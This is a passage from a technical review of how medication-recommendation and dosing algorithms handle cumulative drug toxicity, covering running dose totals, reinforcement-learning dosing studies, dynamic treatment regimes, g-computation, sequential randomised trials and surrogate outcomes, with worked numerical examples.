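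The interaction rate can also fall while the number of interactions rises. SafeDrug recommended about 20 drugs per visit, which make 190 pairs, while the records contained about 11, which make 55. At the published rates, that is roughly eleven flagged pairs per visit for the model and four or five for the doctors. This calculation uses averages and ignores variation between patients, but it shows why a reviewer should ask for the count as well as the rate.

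Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) also point out in *RxEval* that tests of this kind merge all the drugs from a hospital stay into one set, although doctors change prescriptions constantly. In MIMIC-IV, the sets of drugs that doctors prescribed at different times in the same stay had an average overlap of only 0.054, on a scale from 0 (no drugs in common) to 1 (identical sets). A merged set can therefore contain pairs that the patient never took together, and it does not record which drug came first. The class codes also hide important differences. Heparin and enoxaparin share a code, but only heparin is safe in severe kidney failure. Methotrexate treats arthritis at low oral doses and cancer at high intravenous doses.

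Some researchers doubt that the score measures safety. *HiRef* (2025) leaves it out of the main results because the interactions in the underlying database are inferred from statistical associations, and doctors often prescribe the flagged pairs. A model can therefore improve its score by leaving out combinations that patients need. When Yang and colleagues set SafeDrug's target rate to zero, the actual rate fell to 0.73 per cent, but the average number of drugs recommended fell from about 20 to 14, and the overlap with doctors' prescriptions fell from 0.52 to 0.42.

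Recent work has refined the score but done little to account for time. *IngMamba* (Fan, Li and Zhu, 2026) checks pairs of active ingredients as well as pairs of classes. *MedConsultBench* (2026) applies a pairwise score to AI consultation agents and counts only interactions above a set severity. *ReLMem* (2026) gives a model a memory for long patient histories, including the number of days between visits, but the model still outputs drug classes without doses.

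*Self-Evolving Dual-Role Deliberation for Medication Recommendation from Clinical Records* (2026) also scores its system against the Beers and STOPP criteria, two lists of prescriptions that are often unsuitable for older people. The system triggered about 60 per cent fewer warnings on each list than an older model. Some of these criteria concern drugs that a patient has taken for too long, so they come closer to checking a course of treatment. But software can apply those criteria only if it knows when each drug started.

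### Why a better check of the same kind would not help

Suppose two women with breast cancer are each due to receive 60 mg/m² of doxorubicin. They are the same age, and their blood tests and heart scans match. One has already received 120 mg/m² of the drug and the other 420, so this dose would put only the second woman over the hospital's lifetime limit of 450.

A per-decision check takes today's data, x, and the proposed dose, a, and returns a verdict, c(x, a). Both women have the same inputs, as did the two sepsis patients whose fluid totals were missing from the state, so the verdict must be the same too. Today's dose would bring one woman's total to 180 and the other's to 480, so the check should allow the first dose and stop the second. Either verdict is wrong for one of them. More training data or a larger model can't fix this, because neither changes the inputs. A risk score can't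 fix it either, because both women would get the same score.

The argument depends on the two patients looking the same. If the second woman's scan already showed damage, x would differ and a good check could respond to it. For some treatments, a current measurement contains most of what matters about the past. A recent blood level, for instance, can show how much of a drug remains, whoever prescribed it. When the Markov property holds for today's data in this way, a per-decision check has the information it needs. The property fails for harms that leave no trace until late, such as much of the heart damage from doxorubicin.

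Another option is to make the check strict enough that even a long run of permitted doses would be safe. This works in some cases, which a simple calculation can identify.

### Eight equal doses

Take a drug that builds up as the sedative did in the opening case, but with a known safe limit. Suppose that 0.8 of its effect carries over from each dose to the next, that each dose adds 1, and that any level above 4 is unsafe. The level just after dose n is

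1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + … + 0.8ⁿ⁻¹ = (1 − 0.8ⁿ)/0.2.

The table gives this level for each dose. The last column is for a patient who clears the drug half as fast, so about 0.89 of the effect carries over.

| Dose | Level, 0.8 carried over | Level, half-life doubled |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.80 | 1.89 |
| 3 | 2.44 | 2.69 |
| 4 | 2.95 | 3.41 |
| 5 | 3.36 | 4.05 |
| 6 | 3.69 | 4.62 |
| 7 | 3.95 | 5.13 |
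| 8 | 4.16 | 5.59 |

When 0.8 of the level carries over between doses, the eighth dose is the first to take the level above 4, though it is identical to the first dose. A check with access to the level after the seventh dose, 3.95, could calculate how much the patient could safely have next. By the time of the eighth dose, the level has fallen to 0.8 × 3.95 = 3.16, which leaves room for 0.84 of a dose. After that, 0.8 of a dose each time would hold the peak at 4.

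A check with no memory could also keep this patient safe by capping every dose at 0.8, since the level would then never rise above 0.8/0.2 = 4. But the cap would also apply to the first dose, when the patient has none of the drug in her body and may need a lot of it quickly. Doctors often start treatment with a large loading dose for this reason. The safe cap also depends on the interval between doses. If the doses came twice as often, about 0.89 of the effect would carry over from one dose to the next, and the level would climb towards 7.6.

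A cap on each dose cannot keep a lifetime total under a limit. The total never decays, so repeated doses of any fixed size eventually exceed the limit.

### Keeping a running total

Control engineers can handle actions with delayed effects by adding past actions to the state. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for Control Systems with Time Delays* (2026), this restores the Markov property when the delay has a known maximum and the state goes back far enough. But the state becomes very large. With six possible doses and a memory of 15 steps, there are 6¹⁵, or about 470 billion, possible dose histories, and no collection of patient records covers more than a tiny fraction of them.

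Basu, Legault and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of using Reinforcement Learning in Precision Drug Dosing*, replace the whole list with one number, which they call the effective action. It starts at zero and changes at each step by the rule

eₜ = λeₜ₋₁ + aₜ₋₁,

in which aₜ₋₁ is the previous dose and λ is the fraction of the effect that carries over. The policy then receives the present observation together with eₜ. In the example above, with λ at 0.8, the effective action is 3.95 when the eighth dose comes up for decision. Setting λ to 0 gives a policy with no memory of earlier doses. Setting it to 1 gives a plain running total, which is the right memory for a lifetime dose.

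This compression is correct only if the patient is taking one drug, the effects of separate doses add up, and the effect decays exponentially, by the same fraction at every step. Basu and colleagues also leave out the delay before a dose starts to work.

They tested the idea on one virtual adult in a type 1 diabetes simulator. At each step, the learner chose between 0 and 5 units of insulin. It received 10 points for a glucose level between 100 and 150 mg/dL and a small penalty for using insulin. If glucose fell below 70 mg/dL or rose above 200 mg/dL (3.9 and 11.1 millimoles per litre), the run ended with a 100-point penalty.

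Basu and colleagues compared three learners. The plain learner received only the current glucose level. The recurrent learner used a neural network to form its own summary of the last 15 steps. The effective-action learner received the current glucose level and the effective action, with λ set to 0.99. The plain learner scored little better than a fixed table of doses. The effective-action learner did about as well as the recurrent one and needed about a third of the training time, 129 minutes per 10,000 runs compared with 360.

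The scores do not show how the runs ended. In ten test runs, the plain learner gave a small dose at every step, had no information about how much of the earlier insulin was still active, and drove glucose too low every time. The recurrent learner ended with glucose too low in four runs and too high in six. The effective-action learner ended with glucose too high in all ten.

Low glucose is the more urgent danger, so this is an improvement, but it is not good control. The upper limit was strict, though, since the researchers had lowered it from the simulator's usual 350, and people with type 1 diabetes often pass 200 after a meal without an emergency. Basu and colleagues also say that they observed the method avoiding low glucose, but that it doesn't guarantee this. The experiment shows that one number can replace a learned memory with one drug, one patient and a well-tuned λ. Insulin pumps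 in use today track a similar figure, called insulin on board.

### Learning the memory instead

A recurrent learner doesn't need to be given the rate of decay, which is useful when that rate is unknown. In *Recurrent Deep Reinforcement Learning for Chemotherapy Control under Partial Observability*, Kiram, Youkana and colleagues (2026) tested how much this kind of memory helps. Their simulator tracks tumour cells, normal cells, immune cells and the amount of drug in the blood. The reward favours a small tumour, many surviving normal cells and low doses, and a run ends if normal cells fall below 70 per cent of their starting number.

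When the learners could observe everything, memory made little difference. The recurrent learner averaged 389 points, and two memoryless ones averaged 368 and 348. The researchers then hid the number of normal cells and added noise. Two recurrent learners still averaged 380 and 308, but the memoryless ones fell to −50 and −154, with very large differences between training runs. They could still observe the drug's concentration, with some noise, but the concentration did not reveal how much damage earlier doses had done. Because the researchers made both changes at once, the results don't show how much each contributed to the gap.

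General-purpose language models can receive the whole history as text, but they may not use it well. Chen and colleagues gave 16 models a patient's background and a timeline of the hospital stay, and asked them to choose the next drugs, with doses and routes, from a list. The best model picked exactly the right set only 46 per cent of the time. The models did worse later in the stay, when the timeline was longer. Newer models may do better, but a reviewer should test a system on long histories as well as short ones.

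### Using a model of the body

A physiological model is another kind of memory. Its equations describe how the body clears a drug and how an organ responds, and they carry the effects of past doses forward. *Reinforcement learning and Bayesian data assimilation for model-informed precision dosing in oncology* (Maier, Hartung and colleagues, 2021) uses such a model for paclitaxel, a chemotherapy drug that lowers the number of neutrophils, the white blood cells that fight bacterial infection. Doctors grade the fall from 0 (none) to 4 (life-threatening). They don't aim for grade 0, because patients whose counts fall somewhat tend to live longer, which suggests that an unchanged count can mean too little drug.

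Patients in the simulation receive paclitaxel every three weeks for six cycles. Their blood cell counts tend to fall further with each cycle as the bone marrow, which makes the cells, becomes depleted. The simulation carries this depletion over from one cycle to the next, so a patient's count can look acceptable before the fourth dose even though her marrow has less in reserve than before the first.

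One of the methods, data assimilation, also learns about the individual. The software keeps many possible versions of the patient, some of whom clear the drug quickly and some slowly. After each blood test, it gives more weight to the versions that predicted the result well. It then picks the dose that minimises

⅓ × Pr(grade 0) + ⅔ × Pr(grade 4).

A second method uses reinforcement learning to build a decision tree before treatment begins. Its state contains the patient's sex, age, starting neutrophil count and the grade reached in every earlier cycle. Maier and colleagues set the reward at +1 for grades 1 to 3, −1 for grade 0 and −2 for grade 4. They also tested combining the two methods, using the updated model of the patient to refine the tree during treatment.

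In tests on 1,000 virtual patients, all three methods produced fewer grade 4 and grade 0 results than standard dosing, which makes a fixed cut after a grade 4 fall. Grade 4 falls still became more common from cycle to cycle with an existing method that uses the same blood tests but keeps only the most likely estimate of the patient. Maier and colleagues suggest that the software has to remember the uncertainty in its estimate as well as what has happened so far. But the methods also had somewhat different dosing targets, so tracking uncertainty may not explain the whole difference.

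These results probably overstate how well the new methods work, because the virtual patients came from the same kind of model that the dosing software relied on. Real patients also miss doses, drop out and have other side effects, none of which the simulation included.

### When half-lives vary

Suppose the software tracks the eight doses above with λ at 0.8, but the patient's half-life is twice as long as it assumes. After the seventh dose, the software records a level of 3.95 when the true level is 5.13. The patient has been above the safe level since the fifth dose. This mistake may be worse than having no memory, because a doctor who sees a running total is likely to trust it.

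Much of the simulation work barely tests for variation between patients. Basu and colleagues used one virtual patient, and Kiram and colleagues deliberately gave every patient the same response to the drug. *Adaptive Chemotherapy Control under Tumor Heterogeneity via Reinforcement Learning* (Kidane, Motayed and Wang, 2026) did vary the patients, using 100 virtual cases whose tumour growth and drug sensitivity differed by up to 10 per cent in either direction. Real variation can be far larger; the longest half-life in amiodarone's published range is more than nine times the shortest. The software in that study could also observe every population of tumour cells, which no clinic can do.

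The approach of Maier and colleagues handles this problem best, because each blood test corrects the software's estimate of the patient's condition. But it needs a measurement that responds to the harm while treatment continues. Neutrophil counts meet this need because they fall and recover within weeks. For hearing loss or late heart failure, the software might have almost no data to learn from until treatment ended.

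### When drugs combine

For drugs that act separately, a designer can keep one running total for each. Amiodarone and warfarin do not act separately, since amiodarone slows the removal of warfarin. If mₜ is the amount of amiodarone in the body and wₜ the amount of warfarin, the recursion for warfarin becomes

wₜ = λ(mₜ₋₁)wₜ₋₁ + aₜ₋₁.

The carry-over now depends on the other drug, and it keeps changing for months after the last amiodarone tablet. Two separate totals with constant λs would be wrong even if both dose histories were complete.

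A physiological model can include such an interaction if someone has measured it. The paclitaxel simulation left out other medication. Patients with lung cancer usually receive paclitaxel with a platinum drug that can also lower neutrophils, and some receive a growth factor that raises them. A model that includes only paclitaxel would attribute the whole fall in neutrophils to it and overestimate the patient's sensitivity. If her doctors then stopped the platinum drug, the software could keep recommending too little paclitaxel.

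Recurrent learners can model a drug interaction without anyone specifying it by hand, but they need examples of it. A few hundred common drugs form tens of thousands of pairs, even before counting differences in dose or timing, and the records contain very few patients for most pairs.

### When earlier treatment happened elsewhere

The effective action starts at zero, which assumes that the patient has had no earlier treatment. If the true starting value was e₀, the error after k steps is λᵏe₀. With λ at 0.8, about 11 per cent of the error is left after ten steps, so a missing record soon has little effect. With λ at 1 the error never shrinks, as with doxorubicin, where a first course still matters when breast cancer returns ten years later.

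Some hospitals have built a permanent record of such totals. *Leveraging Clinical Informatics Tools to Extract Cumulative Anthracycline Exposure* describes a lifetime dose table in the electronic record at Duke, an American hospital system. The table stores the total for each anthracycline separately, and the researchers converted these totals to an equivalent dose of doxorubicin.

The conversion is a problem when a patient changes hospitals. *Variability in anthracycline dose conversions and cardiotoxicity monitoring* reports a survey of Dutch hospital pharmacists, with replies from 43 of 69 hospitals. The conversion factors differed more than tenfold between hospitals. Some of the limits also differed, though by less. The lifetime limit for mitoxantrone, a related drug, ranged from 80 to 250 mg/m². If one hospital multiplies a dose of 50 mg/m² by 0.5 and another by 5, the same treatment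 is recorded as 25 or 250 mg/m². Hospitals should therefore pass on the name, dose and date of each treatment so the receiving system can do its own conversion.

Even a hospital's own records are incomplete. *Medication adherence, medical record accuracy, and medication exposure in real-world patients* compared the drugs that laboratory tests detected in patients with the drugs in their records. In one cohort, 25 of the 40 patients who tested positive for lorazepam, a sedative, had no prescription for it on record. Of 84 patients with a prescription for amlodipine, 21 showed no trace of it. Amlodipine has a half-life of nearly two days, so most of those 21 had probably not taken it recently. In a second cohort, whose medication lists had been reconciled, only two of 33 amlodipine prescriptions had no matching test result. This suggests that checking the lists helps keep records accurate,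 though the two groups may have differed in other ways.

A treatment recommendation system should therefore store the doses that patients actually received, with dates and sources, and calculate its totals from those entries. A pharmacist who learns of an earlier course can then add it, and the system can recalculate past as well as future totals when there is a better estimate of a half-life. The system also needs a way to record that part of the history is unknown. If the woman with recurrent breast cancer says that she had "some chemotherapy" in another country and nobody can find the notes, the system should record her earlier anthracycline dose as unknown rather than zero, and prompt someone to investigate before it recommends another dose.

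## Choosing treatment rules for the whole course

A system that has a record of earlier treatment still needs a way to choose between treatments whose effects last beyond the next decision. Statistical work on this problem dates to 1986, when the epidemiologist James Robins published a method for studying exposures that change over time, using the example of workers exposed to a workplace hazard. Workers who fall ill tend to leave, so the healthiest people build up the most exposure, and a simple comparison can make the hazard look harmless. The same problem arises when doctors stop a drug in the patients it is harming.

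A dynamic treatment regime (DTR) is a sequence of decision rules, one per stage, each based on the patient's history so far. The statistician Susan Murphy published a method for finding the best DTR in 2003, and Robins published another in 2004. Wang and Tom (2025), in *A tutorial on optimal dynamic treatment regimes*, credit these two papers with founding the field.

### Histories, rules and values

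Take a course of treatment with two decisions. L₁ is what the doctors know before the first decision and A₁ is the treatment they then give. L₂ is what they learn afterwards, including any toxicity, and A₂ is the second treatment. The history at each decision is

H₁ = L₁ and H₂ = (L₁, A₁, L₂).

The first rule, d₁, takes H₁ and returns a treatment, and the second, d₂, does the same with H₂. For a woman with breast cancer, d₂ might be "if she has had less than 300 mg/m² of doxorubicin and her heart scan is normal, give another dose; otherwise change the drug". If Y is the final outcome, with higher numbers better, the value of the regime d = (d₁, d₂) is

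V(d) = E[Y(d)],

the average outcome if every patient in the population followed it. The optimal regime is the one with the highest value.

Because each rule can use the whole history, a regime doesn't depend on the Markov property. But the history grows with every decision, so statisticians usually study regimes with only a few stages. A sepsis policy, by contrast, may involve dozens of decisions for one patient.

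### Three assumptions

Y(d) is the outcome a patient would have had under the regime, but the records contain it only for patients whose treatment matched the regime. Researchers rely on three assumptions to estimate it for everyone else.

The first is consistency, which means that the recorded treatment produced the recorded outcome. This fails when patients don't take their drugs. The patients described earlier had amlodipine on their records, but their tests showed no trace of it. Their outcomes would still count as results of amlodipine.

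The second assumption is that there is no unmeasured confounding at any stage. Among patients with the same recorded history, the doctor's choice must be unrelated to how each patient would have fared under either treatment. Suppose oncologists cancel the fifth cycle of chemotherapy for patients who need help getting out of a chair, but record only "treatment paused". Patients who stop after four cycles will then be frailer than their records suggest, and the fifth cycle will look better than it is. Randomizing treatment at the first stage does not rule out confounding at the second.

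The third is positivity, which requires that patients with any given history had some chance of receiving each treatment under comparison. Wang, Rotnitzky and colleagues (2012), in *Evaluation of Viable Dynamic Treatment Regimes in a Sequentially Randomized Trial*, found that this condition clearly failed in a trial of chemotherapy for advanced prostate cancer. Thirty-five of the 150 men left their assigned sequence because of severe toxicity or cancer progression. Doctors do not ordinarily give such patients more chemotherapy, so the data could not show what would have happened if they had continued. The researchers therefore compared "viable" regimes, which leave the next step to the doctor once severe toxicity or progression occurs.

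Researchers can often detect a positivity failure by counting patients, but they cannot rule out an unrecorded confounder, however much data they have on the recorded variables. They also usually assume that one patient's treatment does not affect another's outcome, which is false for vaccines, as Wang and Tom note.

### Working backwards from the last decision

An invented example has two decisions. The first is between treatments A and B. Treatment A shrinks a tumour quickly but damages the bone marrow, which limits what the patient can tolerate later. Treatment B works more slowly and does less damage. At the second decision, the doctor chooses between a gentle drug and a strong one. The numbers are units of benefit.

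| First treatment | Benefit now | Later benefit, gentle drug | Later benefit, strong drug | Best total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 2 | 0 | 8 |
| B | 4 | 3 | 7 | 11 |

A doctor or program that picks the best treatment at each stage takes A, because 6 is more than 4. After that, the best remaining option is the gentle drug, which brings the total to 8.

Backward induction starts with the second decision and finds the best drug after each possible first treatment. After A, this is the gentle drug, worth 2, and after B, it is the strong drug, worth 7. The next step is to compare the totals for the first treatments. A gives 6 + 2 = 8 and B gives 4 + 7 = 11, so B is the better first treatment. If later benefits are multiplied by a discount factor γ, B is still better as long as γ is above 0.4.

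B's advantage depends on the second treatment. If the second doctor gives the gentle drug after B, the total is 7, which is worse than A followed by the same drug. A hospital that adopts the first rule and ignores the second could therefore do worse than one that adopts neither.

With real patients, outcomes vary and researchers must estimate the averages. Q-learning does this with a function Q, for the quality of a choice. If Y is now the total benefit over both stages,

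Q₂(H₂, a₂) = E[Y | H₂, A₂ = a₂],

V₂(H₂) = the largest value of Q₂(H₂, a₂) over the available a₂,

Q₁(H₁, a₁) = E[V₂(H₂) | H₁, A₁ = a₁].

The researcher first fits a regression that predicts the outcome Y from the history and the second treatment. For each patient, she then replaces the actual outcome with the predicted outcome under the best second treatment. She fits another regression to predict this value from the first treatment and the history before it. With more stages, she repeats the last two steps until she reaches the first decision.

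Errors in the later regressions carry over to the earlier ones. Wang and Tom show that one kind of error is hard to avoid, because taking the better of two treatments puts a bend in V₂ where the best treatment changes, even if a straight line describes Q₂ perfectly. A straight-line model of Q₁ will then usually be wrong. Two remedies are interactive Q-learning, which models the bent part separately, and A-learning, which models only the difference between treatments because that is all a decision requires.

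In a newer approach, Liu, Wang and Zeng (2025), *Simultaneous Feature Selection for Optimal Dynamic Treatment Regimens*, estimate the rules for all stages in one optimisation instead of one stage at a time, so the method doesn't fix a mistaken second rule before it chooses the first. It also discards patient characteristics that don't matter at any stage. In simulations it did as well as or better than many existing methods, and the researchers applied it to records of patients with type 2 diabetes. It allows only two treatments per stage, so a designer would need to extend it to choose among several doses.

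### When earlier treatment changes later health

Ordinary regression can give badly wrong estimates when a treatment causes toxicity that influences the next treatment. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 2,000 patients starting chemotherapy are randomly assigned to a high or low dose, half to each. Doctors then decide whether to continue, and they usually stop if the patient has toxicity.

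| First dose | Toxicity | Patients | Continued treatment | Alive at one year, of those who continued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | No | 400 | 300 | 270 (90%) |
| High | Yes | 600 | 150 | 90 (60%) |
| Low | No | 800 | 600 | 540 (90%) |
| Low | Yes | 200 | 50 | 30 (60%) |

The high dose does its harm by causing toxicity, so a regression that adjusts for toxicity removes that harm from its estimate of how many patients would survive on each dose if everyone continued. The regression compares high-dose and low-dose patients with the same toxicity. At both doses, survival is 90 per cent among patients without toxicity and 60 per cent among those with it, so the dose appears to make no difference.

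Leaving toxicity out is also wrong. Among patients who continued, 80 per cent of the high-dose group and 88 per cent of the low-dose group survived. Both figures are too high, because doctors mostly continued treatment in patients without toxicity.

G-computation, which Robins introduced in 1986, uses toxicity in a different way. It takes the survival rate for each level of toxicity and averages these rates according to how often the first dose causes each level:

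E[Y(a₁, a₂)] = Σ E[Y | a₁, l, a₂] × Pr(l | a₁), summed over each level of toxicity l.

For the high dose this gives 0.4 × 90 + 0.6 × 60 = 72 per cent, and for the low dose 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 60 = 84 per cent. The low dose is better by 12 percentage points.

The same calculation can evaluate a rule. Suppose half of the high-dose patients who stopped because of toxicity were alive at one year. The rule "start high and stop if there is toxicity" would then lead to 66 per cent survival (0.4 × 90 + 0.6 × 50), which is worse than continuing treatment in everyone.

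Weighting is another way to get the same answers. Each patient counts as one divided by the probability of the treatment she received. In the high-dose group, doctors continued treatment in three quarters of the patients without toxicity, so each patient who continued counts as 4/3 of a patient. They continued it in a quarter of those with toxicity, so each who continued counts as four. The weighted group contains 1,000 patients, of whom 720 survive, or 72 per cent. Researchers use similar weights to test learned policies on past records.

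Adjusting for toxicity can also make two doses appear to differ in effect when they don't. Frail patients may develop toxicity even on the low dose, while the high dose causes it in stronger patients too. Among patients with toxicity, the low-dose group will then be frailer on average, and the high dose may look protective. G-computation and weighting avoid this error too, provided the three assumptions hold.

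Real data contain many more variables, so both methods need statistical models. G-computation needs models of the outcome and of how the patient's health changes, while weighting needs a model of the doctors' decisions unless treatment was assigned at random. *A joint longitudinal-survival framework for dynamic treatment regimen evaluation* (Chen and Hartman, 2026) compared the two in simulated trials of 300 patients. On one measure of survival, g-computation identified the best of four regimes in 99.5 per cent of runs and weighting in 71 per cent. The simulated patients came from the same model that the researchers used for g-computation, so the test was close to a best case for that method. When there are strong doubts about that model, they suggest using weighting or a "doubly robust" method, which needs only one of the two methods' models to be right.

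Researchers can also use weighting to compare strategies that start out identical. *De‐Mystifying the Clone‐Censor‐Weight Method for Causal Research Using Observational Data* describes a comparison of immediate and deferred hormone treatment in men whose only sign of returning prostate cancer was a rising blood marker. The immediate strategy gave men three months to start treatment, so a man still untreated after two months, with no progression, was following both strategies. The researchers made a copy of each such man for each strategy, stopped following a copy when his treatment departed from that strategy, and used weights to correct for the dropped copies.

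### Randomising more than once

A sequential multiple assignment randomised trial (SMART) assigns each patient's first treatment at random, then randomises some or all patients again to later treatments, often according to how they responded. It contains several regimes, such as "start with A, continue if it works, and otherwise switch to C". A trial that randomises patients to fixed sequences of treatments can compare those sequences, but *Primer for clinical researchers on innovative trial designs for emergency medicine* points out that it does not compare regimes.

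A SMART satisfies two of the three assumptions by design, whereas records can only make those two plausible. Randomising each decision removes confounding at that decision, and the researchers set the probability of every treatment. *A case study of SMART attributes* adds that trials of a single decision cannot detect delayed effects or interactions between successive treatments. In the example with A and B, a trial of only the first decision would have favoured A. However, patients in a SMART can still drop out for reasons related to their health.

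The prostate cancer trial in which 35 men had to leave their assigned sequence was an early SMART. In *Adaptive Therapy for Androgen-Independent Prostate Cancer*, Thall, Logothetis and colleagues (2007) randomised 150 men among four drug combinations. After each eight-week course, men who had responded continued with the same combination, and those who had not were randomised to one of the other three. This made 12 possible pairs of first and second treatments. Treatment ended after two successful courses in a row or two failures in total.

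| Combination | Drugs | Successful courses |
|---|---|---|
| TEC | Paclitaxel, estramustine, carboplatin | 55 of 96 (57%) |
| KA/VE | Ketoconazole and doxorubicin, alternating with vinblastine and estramustine | 45 of 86 (52%) |
| TEE | Paclitaxel, estramustine, etoposide | 37 of 83 (45%) |
| CVD | Cyclophosphamide, vincristine, dexamethasone | 18 of 65 (28%) |

Forty-four men had two successful courses in a row, 35 with their first combination and nine with their second. TEC followed by KA/VE looked most promising. Median survival with that pair was 26 months, compared with 21 for the other pairs, but chance could easily explain the difference.

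Other statisticians then reached different answers from the same trial. Oliver Bembom and Mark van der Laan used weighting to estimate the overall success rate of each pair, and ranked CVD followed by KA/VE first, although CVD was the worst opening treatment. Wang and colleagues explain that the original analysis could find the best treatment for each course, but not the pair with the best overall result. The top three pairs in the weighted analysis were very close, so that analysis did not show that starting with CVD was right. When Chen and Hartman reanalysed the first 16 weeks using time to progression, TEC followed by KA/VE ranked first again, and no pair that started with CVD was among those that could plausibly be best.

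Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of outcome and how long to measure it. The trial was also too small to distinguish between 12 strategies. In Chen and Hartman's data, only 40 men were randomised a second time. Thall and colleagues had presented their results as hypotheses for a larger trial to test.

The trial also shows how a success measure can miss late harm. One man died of leukaemia with genetic changes typical of cases caused by etoposide, one of the drugs in TEE. The measure covered tumours, symptoms and a blood marker during at most 32 weeks of treatment, so it did not reflect his death. The investigators had also decided not to collect toxicity data once a patient stopped his assigned chemotherapy. Wang and colleagues argue that a SMART should measure every patient's health over the same fixed period, regardless of when treatment stops.

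Few SMARTs are designed mainly to compare whole regimes. *A review of use of external data and update on reporting standards* found that this was the primary aim in 14 of 80 trials. In 65, the primary aim was to find the best treatment at one stage, usually the first.

### Patients who die or drop out

Many patients leave a study before the researchers know their outcome. If a patient leaves after two years, the records show only that she survived at least that long, and statisticians call her outcome censored. An early 2012 method for learning treatment regimes from such data assumed that censoring was unrelated to the patient's health. *Multi-stage optimal dynamic treatment regimes for survival outcomes with dependent censoring* (Cho, Holloway and colleagues, 2022) presents a method that allows censoring to depend on the patient's recorded history. The method can maximise either average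 survival time or the chance of being alive on a chosen date. The choice of date matters for late harm because maximising survival at one year gives no weight to later deaths.

Chen and Hartman's model comes closer to cumulative toxicity because the risk of death or progression at any moment can depend on how long the patient has received each treatment. If the second treatment starts at time τ, the treatment part of the log risk at a later time t is

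γ₁τ + γ₂(t − τ) + αm(t),

in which γ₁ and γ₂ are the effects per unit of time on the first and second treatments, m(t) is the current level of a blood marker and α is the strength of its link to risk. The terms for time on treatment grow in a straight line, so they would fit poorly where risk climbs steeply beyond a certain total, as it does with doxorubicin.

For conditions that come and go, the average may not be the most useful target. Feng, Shi and colleagues instead maximise the chance that each good period lasts longer than a set threshold, in their 2025 conference paper *Beyond Average Value Function in Precision Medicine*. Their example is a phone app for newly qualified doctors, where the aim might be at least four days of good mood every week. The method assumes that dropout is independent of health and treatment, and that each week's result depends only on the current state and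 action. To use it for a toxic drug, a designer would have to include the drug's running total in the state and still account for patients who drop out because of side effects.

When the outcome is something other than survival, some patients may die before it can be measured. In MIMIC-III, 15 per cent of patients with sepsis died before their organ function could be measured at 48 hours. *Evaluating and Learning Optimal Dynamic Treatment Regimes under Truncation by Death* (Park, Lu and Yang, 2025) proposes a method that evaluates treatment rules only in "always-survivors", the patients who would live whatever treatment they received. Nobody can identify these patients directly, so the method estimates how likely each patient is to be one.

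This method is a poor choice for finding fatal toxicity. It assumes that treatment never kills a patient who would have survived without it, and a safety reviewer often needs to check whether that is true. It also leaves out everyone whose survival depends on the treatment. The method could help compare the quality of recovery once other evidence has established the effect on survival.

### Harm after the last recorded stage

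Backward induction, like a reward that stops at discharge, gives no weight to injuries that appear after the last recorded outcome. In the example with A and B, records that ended after the first stage would make A look better. Similarly, if the strong drug at the second stage caused heart failure five years later, records that ended before then would make the drug look safer than it is. Some researchers add limits on risk to a regime, but these limits can't account for injuries missing from the data.

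A common response is to use a surrogate outcome, an early measurement that stands in for a later one. *Adaptive experiments with observational data* (2026) combines a short trial with long-term records. The trial shows how treatment changes the surrogate S, and the records show how the surrogate and the patient's starting characteristics X relate to the long-term outcome Y. If μ(S, X) is the average long-term outcome in the records for patients with those values, and the trial patients resemble those in the records, the estimated effect is

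average of μ(S, X) with treatment − average of μ(S, X) without it.

This requires Y to be independent of treatment once S and X are known. The relationship between the surrogate and the outcome must also be the same in the trial and the records.

Ejection fraction after doxorubicin can fail the first requirement because it reflects heart damage but not leukaemia. Two regimens that leave patients with the same ejection fraction would receive the same prediction even if one caused more leukaemia. In the earlier case of starch in intensive care, a surrogate based on circulation would have been worse, because it would have favoured the more harmful fluid.

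A "surrogate paradox" occurs when treatment moves the surrogate and the real outcome in opposite directions. *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Jointly Longitudinal Outcomes and Surrogate Markers* (2026) offers a way to test whether a surrogate's strength changes over time. It leaves the harder case, in which treatment changes in response to the patient, for future research.

An average can also hide a rare late injury. Suppose a regimen adds two years of life for 95 patients in 100 and takes ten years from the other five. The regimen looks good because the average gain is 1.4 years. *Double/debiased machine learning of quantile treatment effects on long-term outcomes* (2026) estimates how treatment shifts the whole distribution of a long-term outcome, including the worst outcomes. The method still depends on a surrogate to connect the trial with the records. Long-term records are also often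 incomplete. *Identification and Estimation of Long-Term Treatment Effects with Monotone Missing* (2025) deals with patients who drop out permanently, for reasons that may be related to their unobserved outcomes.

*Predicting Long Term Sequential Policy Value Using Softer Surrogates* (2024) relaxes the surrogate requirement for whole policies. In its example, one treatment works for 50 per cent of patients and another for 70 per cent, but patients who have improved after five days do equally well afterwards on either treatment. The method can therefore use the first five days to predict a new policy's long-term value. It gave accurate estimates in simulators of HIV and sepsis treatment, even when its assumption did not hold exactly. It would be much less reliable for aminoglycosides, because two patients can look equally well on day five even though only one will lose her hearing weeks later.

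## Setting limits on risk at each stage and in total

Backward induction finds the regime with the highest average benefit, and that regime can be very toxic if the measure of benefit leaves toxicity out. A designer can subtract harm from the reward or put a limit on the harm.

A hypothetical course of treatment shows how much the choice matters. At each of four decisions, a doctor can give a standard drug or a stronger one. The table shows how much benefit the stronger drug adds, in units, and how much it raises the risk of a serious injury, in percentage points. The risks add up, and no choice changes the effects of a later one.

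| Decision | Extra benefit | Extra risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 6 | 1 |
| 3 | 6 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 1 |

A learner that ignores risk chooses the stronger drug every time, for a benefit of 17 and a risk of 6 points.

### A penalty inside the reward

The oldest approach is to subtract harm from the reward:

reward = benefit − β × harm,

where β is the number of units of benefit that one unit of harm cancels out. With β at 3, the stronger drug is worth using only at decisions 2 and 4, which gives a benefit of 10 and a risk of 2 points.

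*Reinforcement Learning with Action-Derived Rewards for Chemotherapy and Clinical Trial Dosing Regimen* (Yauney and Shah, 2018) describes how researchers at MIT trained a program to plan chemotherapy for glioblastoma, an aggressive brain cancer. At each planned dose, the program could give all of it, part of it or none, and a separate model predicted how the tumour would respond. The program gained points when the tumour shrank and lost points for giving full doses. The researchers trained it on 50 simulated patients, with about 20,000 trial runs for each, then tested it on 50 more.

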